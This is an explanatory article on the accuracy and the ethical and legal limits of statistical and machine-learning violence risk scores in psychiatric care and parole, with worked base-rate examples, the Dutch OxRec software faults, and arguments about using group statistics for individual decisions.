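# Ethical and legal limits on using machine-learning predictions of violence in psychiatric care and parole

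## How violence predictions are made and which decisions they affect

Violence risk assessment means estimating how likely a person is to harm others within a stated period. Psychiatric hospitals, prisons, probation services and parole boards all do it. For a long time they relied on the opinion of an experienced clinician or officer, but many now use a structured instrument as well. The usual result is a *risk score*, a number or category for this likelihood. Researchers have also begun to produce risk scores with machine learning, in which a computer works out from past records how to combine the facts about a person. A high score can contribute to a decision to medicate someone, lock them in a room, keep them in hospital longer or refuse their release.

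Nurses on acute psychiatric wards at Toronto's Centre for Addiction and Mental Health score patients every day on the Dynamic Appraisal of Situational Aggression (DASA), including patients who have committed no crime. The DASA gives one point for each of seven signs present in the past 24 hours: irritability, impulsivity, unwillingness to follow directions, sensitivity to perceived provocation, anger when staff refuse a request, negative attitudes and verbal threats. Moscovici, Farrokhi and colleagues (2024), in *Violence risk prediction in mental health inpatient settings*, studied 3,819 patients scored this way, about half of whom were in hospital involuntarily.

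Suppose a man serving a sentence for wounding in an English prison has a parole hearing coming up. *Parole* is supervised release before a prison sentence ends, decided by a board or similar authority. An official called a prison offender manager assesses him using the Offender Assessment System (OASys), which His Majesty's Prison and Probation Service (HMPPS) uses across England and Wales. The National Offender Management Service's form, *OASys (Offender Assessment System) Full assessment* (2011), lists parole as a reason for an assessment, along with pre-sentence reports, recall to prison and the start of supervised release.

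The psychiatric patient's score covers the next 24 hours and may be lower tomorrow, while the parole applicant's score covers two years and depends heavily on his criminal record, which good behaviour cannot shorten.

### Three kinds of tool

In *structured professional judgement*, a clinician rates a person's risk with the help of a checklist of established risk factors. The HCR-20 (Historical Clinical Risk Management-20), a well-known example from forensic psychiatry, has twenty items covering the person's history (such as earlier violence), present clinical state, and likely circumstances (such as housing and support). Setchi, Madgwick and colleagues (2025) point out in *Risk of Serious Violence of those already known to the Probation Service*, a study for the Ministry of Justice, that such checklists have no underlying weights. The clinician decides how much each item matters for the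 patient, which leaves room for individual detail but also means that two clinicians can fill in the same checklist and disagree.

An *actuarial tool* is a fixed formula that adds up weighted facts about a person to give a risk score. OASys includes one called the Offender Group Reconviction Scale, recently renamed the All Reoffending Predictor. According to *UK*, an article by the civil liberties group Statewatch, staff using the third version of the scale enter the person's gender, number of previous sanctions, age at first sanction and at the current conviction, and type of offence. The calculator returns the percentage likelihood of any proven reoffending within one year and within two years. Nearly all of the inputs are *static factors*, which the person cannot change. The OASys Violence Predictor starts from the scale's result and adds the offender manager's ratings of *dynamic factors*,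 which the person can change, such as drug use and temper control.

An actuarial tool still relies on human judgement to rate its inputs. So does the DASA. Its total is a simple sum, but a nurse has to decide whether a patient who slammed a door was irritable.

In *machine learning* as most people now understand the term, analysts do not choose the form of the formula in advance. Dolatabadi, Tamayo Velasquez and colleagues (2026) describe a recent example, the Predictive Risk Identification for Mental Health Events tool (PRIME), in *Advancing Psychiatric Safety With the Predictive Risk Identification for Mental Health Events*. They trained a neural network on the electronic records of a large psychiatric hospital in Ontario. It uses up to seven days of data on 40 features, including diagnoses, medication, sleep, meals, pulse, earlier incidents, sex, race and sexual orientation, and estimates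 the probability that staff will log an incident in the next 24 hours. The incidents include self-harm and suicide attempts as well as violence. PRIME is not yet in use on wards, but its developers plan a live pilot in which it would only flag patients at high risk. Other models use free text. The meta-analysis *Predicting criminal and violent outcomes in psychiatry* covers one that Menger and colleagues built from doctors' and nurses' notes.

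### From training data to action

The prisoner's score is based on large samples of other people serving prison and community sentences. Ministry of Justice analysts recorded facts about them and followed them for two years in the community. HMPPS's *Risk of Serious Harm Guidance 2020* (2020), revised in March 2026, defines the outcome as proven reoffending, which means a new offence within two years for which the person later receives a sanction. This is a *proxy outcome*, a recorded event that stands in for violence itself, so it leaves out assaults that nobody reports.

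Hospital data have a similar problem. Moscovici and colleagues counted verbal aggression as a violent incident, so a patient could be counted as violent for shouting at a nurse. They also counted aggression towards property, and seclusion or restraint where staff had recorded harm to others as the reason.

The analysts next look for facts that were more common among people who reoffended, and give each a weight. In 2025 the violence predictors in OASys did this by *logistic regression*, a standard statistical method. Write x₁, x₂ and so on for the facts about a person and b₁, b₂ and so on for their weights. The model forms a total,

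z = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₙxₙ

and converts it into a probability between 0 and 1:

p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

In an invented example, a man's total is −2, which gives him a probability of about 12%. A recorded alcohol problem with a weight of 1 would raise his total to −1 and his probability to about 27%. The same weight would raise a 50% probability to 73%. The analysts choose the weights that best fit the people in the sample and don't change them until they revise the tool.

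A percentage doesn't determine what staff should do, so somebody has to choose a *cut-off*, the score at or above which staff treat a person as high risk. Anyone who reaches it is a *flagged person*. The DASA shows how much this choice matters. Under the standard bands in Toronto, a score of 0 or 1 is low, 2 or 3 is moderate, and 4 or more is high. On a Finnish admission ward that Kaunomäki, Jokela and colleagues (2017) describe in *Interventions following a high violence risk assessment score*, a score of 1 already counted as moderate. Moscovici and colleagues also tried an alternative in which "high" began at 6. By their counts, relabelling the same daily scores this way reduces the number labelled high from 6,743 to 2,184.

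The cut-off for rare, serious offences can be very low. In January 2026, HMPPS added advice for staff to take note of scores above the average of 1.6% on its predictor of serious reoffending.

In the prisoner's case, a person decides the label rather than taking it straight from the formula. The CSA Centre's *What information does the Probation Service hold that may be useful?* describes a four-step process that starts with calculating the predictor scores, moves on to assessing risk and protective factors, and ends in a rating of low, medium, high or very high risk of serious harm. HMPPS defines serious harm as a life-threatening or traumatic event from which recovery can be expected to be difficult or impossible. It states that the score from its predictor for sexual offences does not automatically fix the level at which staff manage someone. The risk rating goes into the papers for the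 parole hearing.

Ward staff can act on a score within hours. Over six months, the Finnish staff recorded 217 scores of 4 or more, from 64 patients, and in 198 of those instances they intervened at least once to reduce the risk. Kaunomäki and colleagues counted 400 interventions. The most common was extra medication by mouth (134), followed by seclusion, meaning confinement alone in a room (63), and a focused talk with a nurse (43). Staff gave 15 injections without consent and used mechanical restraint nine times. The study had no comparison ward, so it cannot show how many of these patients staff would have medicated or secluded without a score.

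### The decisions and who makes them

Risk scores inform decisions that differ in who makes them and in whether the person being assessed has been through a criminal court.

| Decision | Who decides | Does the person have a conviction? |
|---|---|---|
| Ward observation, seclusion and restraint | Nurses and doctors on the ward | Often not, though forensic wards also take people from the criminal courts |
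| Civil commitment | In England and Wales, usually an approved mental health professional acting on two doctors' recommendations; in the United States, usually a judge | Not necessarily |
| Discharge from commitment | The treating clinician, or a tribunal or court on review | Not necessarily |
| Parole | A parole board or similar authority | Yes, and the sentence is still running |
| Supervision conditions | The parole or prison authorities set them; a probation or parole officer applies them | Yes |
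| Sentence length | A judge or magistrates | Yes, but the court has not yet passed sentence |

*Civil commitment* is detention in hospital under mental health law, and it does not require a criminal conviction. When it is based on danger to others, it is clearly *preventive detention*, meaning confinement justified by what a person may do rather than as punishment for what they did. Refusing parole is harder to classify, because the original sentence already authorises the confinement and the parole board is deciding whether to end it early.

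A patient's legal status also affects which measures hospital staff may use. Of the 400 interventions in the Finnish study, 106 were of kinds that Finland's Mental Health Act allows only for patients in involuntary treatment or under observation. Staff may therefore use measures on a detained patient with a DASA score of 5 that they may not use on a voluntary patient with the same score.

At sentencing, the score reaches the judge through a probation officer's report. The Sentencing Act 2026 created a presumption in favour of suspended sentences in certain cases, which a court can set aside if it finds a significant risk of harm to a particular individual. The Probation Service (2026) has told courts that it will continue to assess risk in pre-sentence reports but will not recommend whether that exception applies. Setchi and colleagues similarly write that actuarial scores are never the sole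 basis for a decision about an offender, though they affect the sentence plan and how staff manage the risk. Statewatch lists further uses, including decisions about the type of prison, access to education and rehabilitation programmes, and bail, where the person may have no conviction.

### Terms for accuracy

The case for using these scores in decisions depends partly on how often they are right, which can be measured in several ways. The *base rate* is the share of a population that is violent within the period the prediction covers. A *false positive* is a flagged person who would not have been violent.

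The *true positive rate*, or *sensitivity*, is the share of people a tool flags among those who would be violent. The *false positive rate* is the share it flags among those who would not be violent, and *specificity* is the share of that same group it does not flag. The *positive predictive value* is the share of flagged people who would be violent. It is easy to mistake for sensitivity, but a tool can flag nearly everyone who would be violent and still be wrong about most of the people it flags.

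The *AUC* (area under the curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen violent person scores higher than a randomly chosen non-violent one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect ranking. *Calibration* is how closely predicted rates match observed rates. For example, about 20% of people given a 20% risk should turn out to be violent. *External validation* means testing a model on people from a different place or time than those it was built on.

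### OASys and the label "AI"

OASys dates from 2001. Figures obtained by Statewatch show that the OASys database held more than seven million scores in January 2025, and that 9,420 assessments were completed in one week of that month. There is no agreement on whether OASys counts as artificial intelligence.

Statewatch says that OASys counts as AI because it "uses machine learning". *Artificial Intelligence in Probation* (McClory-Tiarks, Paterson-Young and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the probation inspectorate, calls OASys a structured actuarial framework and contrasts it with AI. The paper is not quite consistent, since its opening list of AI technologies includes "statistical prediction models", which fairly describes the OASys predictors.

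Researchers also differ on which methods count as machine learning. *Predicting criminal and violent outcomes in psychiatry* includes a six-variable logistic regression among its machine-learning studies. Kozhevnikova, Yukhnenko and colleagues (2026), in *Machine learning for violence prediction*, reserve the term for "black box" methods such as neural networks, whose workings are hard to follow, and would exclude that regression. The label "actuarial" does not show whether a tool was built with machine learning, because it describes what the tool does with its inputs, not how analysts arrived at the formula. HMPPS now defines actuarial instruments as using "statistical or machine learning algorithms".

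The two camps seem to disagree more about the meaning of "machine learning" than about OASys. A computer found the weights in OASys's violence predictors by fitting them to data, which is learning in a weak sense. But Statewatch also describes machine learning as a system adapting how it functions, and the logistic regressions do not change from one prisoner to the next. McClory-Tiarks and colleagues note that the tools need to be revalidated as patterns of offending change, because their predictions can become less accurately calibrated.

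Whether OASys counts as AI still matters, because some rules apply only to AI. The European Union's AI Act, which does not bind England and Wales, places its duties on "AI systems", defined partly by whether software infers its outputs from the input it receives. In England and Wales, the inspectorate's paper proposes a framework that could serve as a mandatory check before the Probation Service adopts any AI tool. If OASys is not AI, that check would cover software that summarises meetings but not the scores with the most influence on people's liberty. The Ministry of Justice's working definition, as reported in WiredGov's *AI Action Plan for Justice* (2025), is broad enough to suggest that OASys is AI, because it includes technology that lets machines process data, make inferences and provide recommendations. It would be safer to base the duties on what a score is used for than on whether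 the software counts as AI.

The argument over whether logistic regression counts as machine learning may not last. Setchi and colleagues tested newer methods on the records of 274,811 people and recommended that the ministry consider Explainable Boosting Machines for future predictors. These fit a curve to the data for each fact instead of giving it a single weight, and most people would readily call them machine learning.

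OASys is also due to be replaced by a new system, Assessing Risks, Needs and Strengths (ARNS). In October 2025 a minister told Parliament that a small group of practitioners was testing ARNS in four probation regions and that parts of it would roll out nationally from March 2026 (Parallel Parliament, *Administration of Justice*, 2025). The sentence-planning part launched nationally in April 2026, according to the UK Government's *Prisons and probation*, whose entries up to September 2026 list no launch of the risk-assessment part. Under the HMPPS guidance of March 2026, staff still calculate every predictor through OASys, so a prisoner preparing for a hearing at the end of 2026 will probably have an OASys score.

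## How accurate the predictions are

In most of the groups that hospitals and parole boards assess, few people would be violent. With even a moderate error rate among the rest, the predictions will flag more people wrongly than correctly.

### Base rates and wrong flags

If 10% of 1,000 prisoners will commit a violent offence within two years of release, a tool with 70% sensitivity and 70% specificity would flag 70 of the 100 who will be violent and miss 30. It would also flag 270 of the 900 who will not be violent. A parole board would therefore see 340 flagged prisoners, of whom 70 would be violent, which is a positive predictive value of about 21%.

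Predicting violence is harder for ward staff because the period is so short. Suppose 1% of patients are violent on a given day, and an equally accurate tool scores 1,000 patients for that day. It flags 7 of the 10 who will be violent and 297 of the 990 who will not. Its positive predictive value is about 2%.

| | Prison, base rate 10% | Ward, base rate 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Violent, flagged | 70 | 7 |
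| Violent, not flagged | 30 | 3 |
| Not violent, flagged | 270 | 297 |
| Not violent, not flagged | 630 | 693 |
| Positive predictive value | 21% | 2% |

The general formula is

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × base rate) / (sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate))

Before anyone uses the tool, the odds that a prisoner will be violent are 1 to 9, and the odds for a patient are 1 to 99. A flag multiplies both odds by the same factor, sensitivity / (1 − specificity), which here is 70/30, or about 2.3. For half of all flags to be right, a flag would have to multiply the odds by 9 for prisoners and by 99 for patients, who start from much lower odds. If sensitivity stayed at 70%, specificity would have to be about 92% for prisoners and 99.3% for patients.

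The tool is right much more often about the people it does not flag, mainly because most people in both groups would not be violent anyway. About 95% of the unflagged prisoners and 99.6% of the unflagged patients would not be violent, compared with 90% of all the prisoners and 99% of all the patients.

Real tools have long shown the same pattern. Fazel, Singh and colleagues (2012), in *Use of risk assessment instruments to predict violence and antisocial behaviour*, pooled 73 samples with 24,827 people, assessed with checklists and actuarial tools. For the violence tools, 41% of people rated moderate or high risk went on to offend violently, and 91% of those rated low risk did not. Sensitivity was 92%, but specificity was only 36%, so the tools flagged nearly two-thirds of the people who did not offend. A flag raised the estimated odds that a person would offend violently by a factor of only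 about 1.4. The positive predictive value was higher than in the invented prison because violence was more common in these samples.

### Why AUC and calibration do not reveal this

The AUC compares one violent person with one non-violent person, so it does not depend on how many of each there are. If the two groups' scores follow bell curves of equal width, the invented tool has an AUC of about 0.77 both in the prison and on the ward.

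The AUC also stays the same wherever staff put the cut-off. Suppose the parole board decides that 270 wrong flags are too many and raises the cut-off until specificity reaches 95%. Under the same assumption about the curves, sensitivity falls to about 28%. The tool now correctly flags about 28 of the 100 prisoners who will be violent and misses the other 72. It also wrongly flags 45 prisoners, so its positive predictive value is 38%. A tool with an AUC of 0.77 can therefore have a positive predictive value of 2%, 21% or 38%, depending on the base rate and the cut-off.

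Good calibration does not guarantee useful predictions either. Suppose the ward tool gives every flagged patient a risk of 2.3% and everyone else a risk of 0.4%. Those are the rates in the example, so the tool is perfectly calibrated, yet about 98% of its flags are wrong. A tool that gave every patient a risk of 1% would also be perfectly calibrated, but it could not distinguish higher-risk patients from lower-risk ones.

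Calibration still matters to people who read the score. If a parole board reads "40%" but only 20% of people with that score reoffend, the board is assuming twice the actual risk. A nurse could tell from a well-calibrated 2.3% how weak the warning is, but only if the software shows the percentage and not just the word "high".

### What the published models achieve

The most thorough survey of machine-learning models for violence is the 2026 review from Oxford by Kozhevnikova and colleagues. They found 38 studies published up to September 2025, describing 40 "black box" models built on data from more than 2.3 million people. The models' AUCs range from 0.50 to 0.98 according to the abstract, but from 0.63 to 0.99 in the table of studies. Sixteen of the models have AUCs between 0.70 and 0.80, about where the invented tool would be.

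The reviewers checked each study for weaknesses in its choice of participants, predictors, outcomes and analysis, and rated 31 of the 38 at high risk of bias. Only eight studies reported calibration. In six, a predictor may have been part of the definition of the outcome, as would happen if a record of seclusion served both as a warning sign and as evidence of violence.

Small samples were the most common problem in the analysis. When a model has many possible predictors but few violent people to learn from, it can find combinations that fit those people by coincidence, which is called *overfitting*. Under the guideline the reviewers used, models of this kind need more than 20 violent outcomes per predictor. Six models met this standard, and 20 had fewer than 10 outcomes per predictor. One Canadian model of inpatient violence had 26 violent outcomes and 67 predictors, so its AUC of 0.91 is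 hard to trust.

External validation is the natural check on overfitting, and only three of the 38 studies reported any. They cover four models, and the AUC fell in every case:

| What the model predicts | AUC in development | AUC in external validation | External data from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent crime | 0.81 | 0.77 | A later period |
| Violent reoffending within six months | 0.85 | 0.69 | Another place |
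| Violent reoffending within two years | 0.78 | 0.68 | Another place |
| Violent behaviour in general | 0.98 | 0.91 | Another place |

The two reoffending models come from one American study, the only one in the review that took every recommended step against bias. It had 43 violent outcomes per predictor for one model and 208 for the other. A small sample therefore cannot explain the models' loss of accuracy, which suggests that patterns of reoffending differ from place to place.

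A model built at one hospital can also be less accurate at another. In 2019 Menger and colleagues reported in *JAMA Network Open* on models that predicted violence from clinical notes at two Dutch psychiatric institutions. Each model did reasonably well at the institution where it was built, with AUCs of about 0.80 and 0.76. When the researchers applied each model to the other institution's patients, the AUCs fell to about 0.72 and 0.64. One likely reason is that staff at different hospitals write about patients differently.

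Kozhevnikova and colleagues conclude that none of the 40 models can be recommended for use. They add that earlier reviews of forensic and sentencing tools found similar faults in both machine-learning and ordinary regression tools. They also found that studies led by clinicians tended to have weaker analysis, while the better studies by computer scientists often tested a method without addressing a clinical problem. Only six teams had both kinds of specialist in leading positions.

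### PRIME on the ward

PRIME, the Ontario model of ward incidents, avoids some of these weaknesses. Dolatabadi and colleagues divided the records of 4,651 patients from January 2020 to August 2024 into 403,098 periods of 24 hours. Their neural network processes the preceding days in order and carries information forward from one to the next. A component called an attention mechanism gives more weight to the days that matter most for the prediction. In use, the model also takes its own prediction for the previous day as an input.

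The researchers trained the final version of PRIME on data from 2020 to 2023 and tested it on 2024 data from the same hospital. The test covered 900 patients, 48,313 periods and 2,106 incidents, a base rate of about 4.4%. The AUC was 0.83, or 0.81 in some of the article's figures, and predicted risks closely matched observed rates. However, PRIME predicted only 30% of incidents (its sensitivity), compared with about 75% in the earlier tests that the researchers used to choose between models.

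The main results do not include a positive predictive value, the share of flags that are correct, and AUC and sensitivity are not enough to calculate one. It can be roughly estimated by assuming that each incident fell in a separate period. PRIME would then have made about 630 correct flags. With a specificity of 95%, it would also have made about 2,300 false flags, for a positive predictive value of about 21%. With a specificity of 98%, it would have made about 920 false flags, for a value of about 41%. Some correct flags might also have been for self-harm rather than violence.

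The Brier score, a measure of overall error, should also be interpreted in light of the base rate. It is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, counted as 1 for an incident and 0 for none. PRIME scored 0.036, which the researchers describe as strong. On the same assumption, a forecast that gave every patient a 4.4% risk every day would have scored about 0.042.

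Incidents at the hospital were also very unevenly spread. Seventy per cent of patients had none, while 22 patients had more than 83 each. Staff hardly need software to identify those 22, so the more useful test is on patients with no incidents in the training data. For these patients, PRIME's AUC was 0.62, while the DASA, the nurses' seven-item rating, had an AUC of 0.50, which is no better than guessing.

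Over the whole test, PRIME had an AUC of 0.81 and the DASA 0.61, but the comparison favoured PRIME. The DASA rates aggression, and the researchers tested it against incidents that included self-harm and suicide attempts. They also reduced its eight possible scores to two categories, with 2 or more counting as "at risk", so patients who scored 2 and 7 ranked equally. Other studies have found AUCs for the DASA as high as 0.82. PRIME probably does rank this hospital's patients better for incidents of all kinds, but we don't yet know whether it predicts violence better than the nurses do.

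### Machine learning against simpler methods and clinicians

Machine learning usually predicts little or no better than ordinary regression. Kozhevnikova and colleagues explain that most of the models in their review used routine records with a moderate number of predictors, and that complex methods do not typically improve predictions from such data. They cite a 2019 review by Christodoulou and colleagues, which found no benefit over logistic regression in clinical prediction generally, and an Austrian study of violent reoffending that found the same. Logistic regression also tends to be better calibrated and more stable on routine data. Kozhevnikova and colleagues advise keeping black-box methods for large and complex datasets.

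Seena Fazel, the senior author of that review, has a stake in the older approach because he led the Dutch validation of OxRec, a regression tool. That is a reason to look at evidence from people who favour newer methods, but PRIME does not provide a good test. Dolatabadi and colleagues compared their network with two other machine-learning methods and not with logistic regression. Those two methods had AUCs between 0.51 and 0.54, close to guessing and worse than the nurses' ratings. Methods with access to a patient's diagnosis, medication and recent behaviour ought to do much better, so the comparison models were probably badly suited to how the researchers had arranged the data.

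Language models have not yet made these predictions more accurate. Five studies in the Oxford review used software to analyze the text of police reports or medical records. One used BERT, an early language model from Google, to predict inpatient violence and achieved an AUC of 0.78, about the same as many models that use no text. That study reported neither calibration nor external validation.

Complex models are more likely to improve predictions on psychiatric wards than in parole. A patient's sleep, medication and behaviour change from day to day, and some risk factors raise the danger most in the first week after they appear. Models that are updated often can use that information. Criminal records change slowly, so complex models can add less to parole predictions.

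Clinicians working without a tool predict violence less accurately than the tools do, but their predictions still have some value. A training podcast for Dutch probation staff exaggerated when it told them that their own judgement was as reliable as tossing a coin. The Dutch justice inspectorate (Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid) reported the podcast's claim in *Risicovol algoritmegebruik* (2026). *The accuracy of predictions of violence to others* (Lidz, Mulvey and Gardner, 1993) followed patients from a psychiatric emergency department for six months. Of the patients whom clinicians had expected to be violent, 53% were, against 36% of a comparison group. The clinicians did better than chance for men but not for women.

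### The outcomes nobody sees

Every figure so far depends on knowing who was violent. But once staff have detained or treated a flagged person, nobody can observe what that person would have done without the intervention.

Researchers can follow the applicants whom a parole board releases, but they can't observe whether those it refuses would have been violent if released. If the board refuses people partly for reasons missing from the data, such as threats they made at the hearing, the refused applicants will be more dangerous than released applicants with the same score. A model trained only on released applicants will then underestimate the risk of those refused. If the board refuses people because their original crimes were notorious, the model may instead overestimate their risk.

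Laqueur and Copus (2024), in *An Algorithmic Assessment of Parole Decisions*, built a model using data on people whom the New York parole board had released. They then tested it on people who were denied parole but later left prison when their sentences expired. They estimated that the board could have more than doubled its release rate without increasing arrests for violent felonies. The test is informative but imperfect, because the people in it were older and had spent longer in prison than if they had been paroled. It also excludes anyone still in prison.

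Treatment makes a tool's accuracy hard to measure on a ward because it prevents some of the violence the tool predicts. Suppose a tool flags 100 patients, 30 of whom would attack someone if staff did nothing. Staff medicate all 100, which stops 20 of the 30. The ward's records then show 10 violent patients and 90 apparent false positives, so the positive predictive value appears to be 10% instead of 30%. Staff cannot tell from the records which 20 of the 90 would have attacked someone without medication.

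When a flagged patient stays calm after treatment, neither the hospital nor its critics can use that outcome to show whether the flag was right, because the treatment may have prevented violence or the patient may have been harmless all along. Intervening can also make a wrong flag look right. If staff try to seclude a flagged patient who then hits out in the struggle, the flag will look correct in the incident log, even though the response to it caused the violence. On the Finnish admission ward, staff intervened after nearly every high score, so the log alone could not have shown how accurate those scores were.

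Retraining a model on records from a ward that acts on its flags can make this worse, because the updated model may rate the signs that led to medication as harmless. Kozhevnikova and colleagues suggest *causal* machine learning, which tries to estimate what difference an intervention makes, but it needs experiments or something close to them. A hospital could choose at random which wards see the scores, then compare assaults and restraint between wards. This would show whether using the scores helps, but not what a particular patient would have done without intervention.

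### OxRec in the Netherlands

Even a well-tested formula can give wrong results when an organisation builds it into its own software. OxRec (the Oxford Risk of Recidivism tool) uses thirteen facts about a person to estimate the probability of reoffending within two years, with separate estimates for any offence and for violence. The three Dutch probation organisations adopted it in 2018 for their reports to prosecutors, courts and prisons, and used it more than 43,500 times a year in 2023 and 2024. Courts may consider such reports when deciding whether to send someone to prison or release a prisoner early.

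The inspectorate examined the code in 2025. *Risicovol algoritmegebruik* reports that since 2018 the software had applied the formula for prisoners to people who were not in prison, and vice versa. This made estimates too low for prisoners and too high for everyone else. The software also treated people who had spent less than six months in custody as non-prisoners, so the swap gave them the right formula by accident. In the calculation for general reoffending, the weight for drug problems was 0.512 instead of the published 0.571.

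Other problems came from how the probation services had adapted the tool. Its weights came from data on Swedish prisoners from 2001 to 2009, but the services also used it on Dutch suspects who had not been convicted. Eleven of the thirteen facts had different definitions in the two countries. In Sweden, for example, having a job meant paid work, while the Dutch version also counted volunteering and looking after children. The software had no place to record severe mental illness, so it scored everyone as if they had none, and people with psychosis got scores that were too low. The AUC was 0.68 in the Dutch validation study, down from 0.75 in Sweden. The study also found that OxRec overestimated risk, so the developers lowered everyone's results without re-estimating the weights.

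To measure the combined effect, the inspectorate ran simulations over all possible combinations of inputs, with and without the faults:

| Risk category given by the faulty software | Any reoffending | Violent reoffending |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 78.8% | 94.2% |
| Too low | 14.4% | 4.2% |
| Too high | 6.7% | 1.7% |

The category was wrong in about 21% of cases for general reoffending and 6% for violence. The violence figure was lower because the two formulas differ less for violence. Applied to 43,500 assessments a year, 21% would be about 9,000, but this is not a count of people, because some combinations of facts are much more common than others and the inspectorate did not recalculate the scores in past reports.

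A routine calibration check could have caught the swap by comparing predicted and actual reoffending among prisoners, which would have shown that the predictions were too low. If the two formulas differ mainly in their starting level, swapping them leaves the order of people within each group almost unchanged, so an AUC for prisoners alone would have looked normal. The probation services did no periodic validation, and their software tests were too limited to find the error.

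The inspectorate warned the boards of the probation organisations in July 2025 and later recommended that they fix the faults quickly or stop using OxRec for the time being. The organisations corrected the swapped formulas that autumn and suspended the tool on 12 February 2026, the day the report came out. *Beleidsreactie onderzoek Inspectie JenV naar gebruik van algoritmes bij de reclassering* (Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid, 2026) presents the suspension as the probation services' own decision and mentions no order from the ministry. Staff now assess risk with a structured questionnaire and measures such as a second colleague's review. The services intend to bring OxRec back after they have verified all the software and made the other improvements.

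A member of parliament asked how many serious violent offenders had got out early because of the errors. The state secretary replied that nobody can establish afterwards whether the errors changed the probation officers' advice, let alone a court's decision, because each report rested on a human judgement that cannot be reconstructed (Struijs and Van Bruggen, 2026, *Vragen van het lid Struijs (50PLUS) aan de Staatssecretaris*). The state secretary also promised parliament a progress report in the autumn of 2026, but the ministry did not appear to have published one by early December.

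## Whether a group statistic can justify a decision about one person

Suppose OxRec's software had worked as intended and given a prisoner a 40% risk of violent reoffending within two years. If the tool is well calibrated, about 40 of every 100 people with that score will commit a violent offence in that time. The parole board cannot tell from the score whether this man is among the 40. His lawyer could fairly object that the board would be keeping him in prison because of what other people did.

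The objection combines three complaints. The first is statistical, that 40% may be a good estimate for the group but is too imprecise to use for him. The second is that even if the figure is sound, a fact about a group is not evidence about him. The third is that even if it is evidence, a board that acts on it fails to treat him as an individual.

### Margins of error for one person

The psychologists Hart, Michie and Cooke (2007) argued in *Authors' reply*, a response to critics of a paper they had published that year, that actuarial tools estimate an individual's risk with almost no precision. Their evidence included the Violence Risk Appraisal Guide (VRAG), which sorts people into nine categories. Of 116 people in the fifth category, 41 (35%) committed another violent act after release. The psychologists calculated two 95% confidence intervals, which are ranges produced by a method that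 captures the true value in 95% of samples. The interval was 27% to 44% for the group and 3% to 91% for one member of it.

They got the second range by entering a sample size of one into a standard formula for groups. Imrey and Dawid (2015), in *A Commentary on Statistical Assessment of Violence Recidivism Risk*, explain that this doesn't work because the formula assumes a sample of whole people, each of whom either reoffends or does not. With a sample of one and a rate of 35%, about a third of a person would have to reoffend. Shrinking the sample also can't turn an estimate about a group into an estimate about one of its members.

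A coin toss illustrates the mistake. The chance of heads is known to be exactly 50%, even though nobody can predict a single toss. Yet the same formula, applied to a sample of one, gives a range of 5% to 95% for that chance.

The range for a group reflects uncertainty that more data reduces. Imrey and Dawid calculate that if 13% of a sample reoffend, the range is 8% to 21% for 107 people and 12.8% to 13.2% for 100,000. Even without new data, using the trend across all nine categories in the original VRAG data narrows the fifth category's range to between 27% and 35%.

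It is harder to say what the man's "own" risk would be. Imrey and Dawid compare two imaginary populations. In one, everybody has a 60% chance of reoffending. In the other, 60% of people are certain to reoffend and 40% are certain not to. For two people drawn at random from either population, there is a 36% chance that both reoffend, a 48% chance that only one does, and a 16% chance that neither does. The probabilities also match for larger samples, so records with one outcome per person can't show which population they came from. Doctors can estimate one patient's risk of migraine by counting the patient's migraines over many months, but a parole board can't release a man several times to see how often he attacks someone.

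A score is what Imrey and Dawid call an "individualized" risk, meaning the average risk for people who share certain recorded facts. No method can provide a narrow margin of error for a truly individual risk, so decision-makers who insisted on one would have to give up clinical assessment too. Skeem and Monahan, in *Current Directions in Violence Risk Assessment*, also regard group-based instruments as useful for assessing an individual.

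The statisticians are right about the formula, but Hart and colleagues were right that people with the same score can differ in important ways the tool does not record. One man with a 35% score may have had a disabling stroke since his last offence, while another may have told his cellmate whom he plans to attack. The sensible response is to find out such facts and use them. Imrey and Dawid themselves would not expect many people to ignore a physical incapacity because a formula leaves it out.

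### Evidence about the person or only about the group

The complaint about evidence comes from a puzzle about trials. The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen imagined a rodeo with 1,000 spectators, only 499 of whom had paid. The organisers kept no record of who bought tickets, so they sue one spectator at random. The probability that he did not pay is 50.1%, which meets the civil standard of "more likely than not". Yet most people think the spectator should win, and many would still think so if only ten people had paid.

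*Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge* (Enoch, Spectre and Fisher, 2012) begins with two cases in which a bus causes harm. In the first, a witness who is right about 70% of the time identifies the bus as a Blue Bus Company bus, and a court will readily rely on that testimony. In the second, there is no witness, but the company runs 70% of the buses in the area. Courts are reluctant to find against the company on that basis, even though the probability is the same.

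The philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson argued in 1986 that the difference is causal. The witness named the company because the bus belonged to it, but this bus had no such role in producing the market-share figure. Enoch and colleagues appeal instead to *sensitivity*. A belief is sensitive if the person would not have held it had it been false. If the bus had belonged to a rival, the witness would probably have named the rival, but a belief based on market share would have been the same.

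Neither Thomson's test nor the sensitivity test carries over easily to predictions. A future assault has not yet caused anything, so Thomson's test would exclude every prediction of violence, including a psychiatrist's. The man's score at his hearing would fail the sensitivity test because it would be the same whether or not he hurt anyone in the next two years. By that standard, nobody knows that ice left on a hot pavement will melt, because they would have expected it to melt even if it had somehow stayed frozen. Tests this strict cannot show what is wrong with actuarial scores in particular.

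Both tests are more useful when applied to the man's present state, which does leave traces. A plan to attack a former partner may lead him to write threatening letters now and to attack her later, so the letters are evidence about him in Thomson's sense. A board can also ask whether each input to a score would differ if he were no longer dangerous. His age at first conviction would stay the same, but a rating of his temper control might change, as might a nurse's DASA rating of a patient's last 24 hours. This favours daily ward scores over parole scores built mainly on static factors, and it also counts against a clinician who relies on an old file.

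Sensitivity may explain the intuition about trials without showing that courts should follow it. *Does Legal Epistemology Rest on a Mistake?*, a later paper by the same three authors, warns against valuing knowledge for its own sake in law. Enoch and Fisher, in *Sense and “Sensitivity”*, add a practical argument. If a court will hold a spectator liable on attendance figures whether or not he paid, he has no reason to buy a ticket. Similarly, a prisoner has a reason to finish a course or stay out of fights if dynamic factors count towards parole, but not if his release depends on facts fixed when he was fifteen. The argument is weaker on an acute ward, where some patients are too ill to respond to the incentive.

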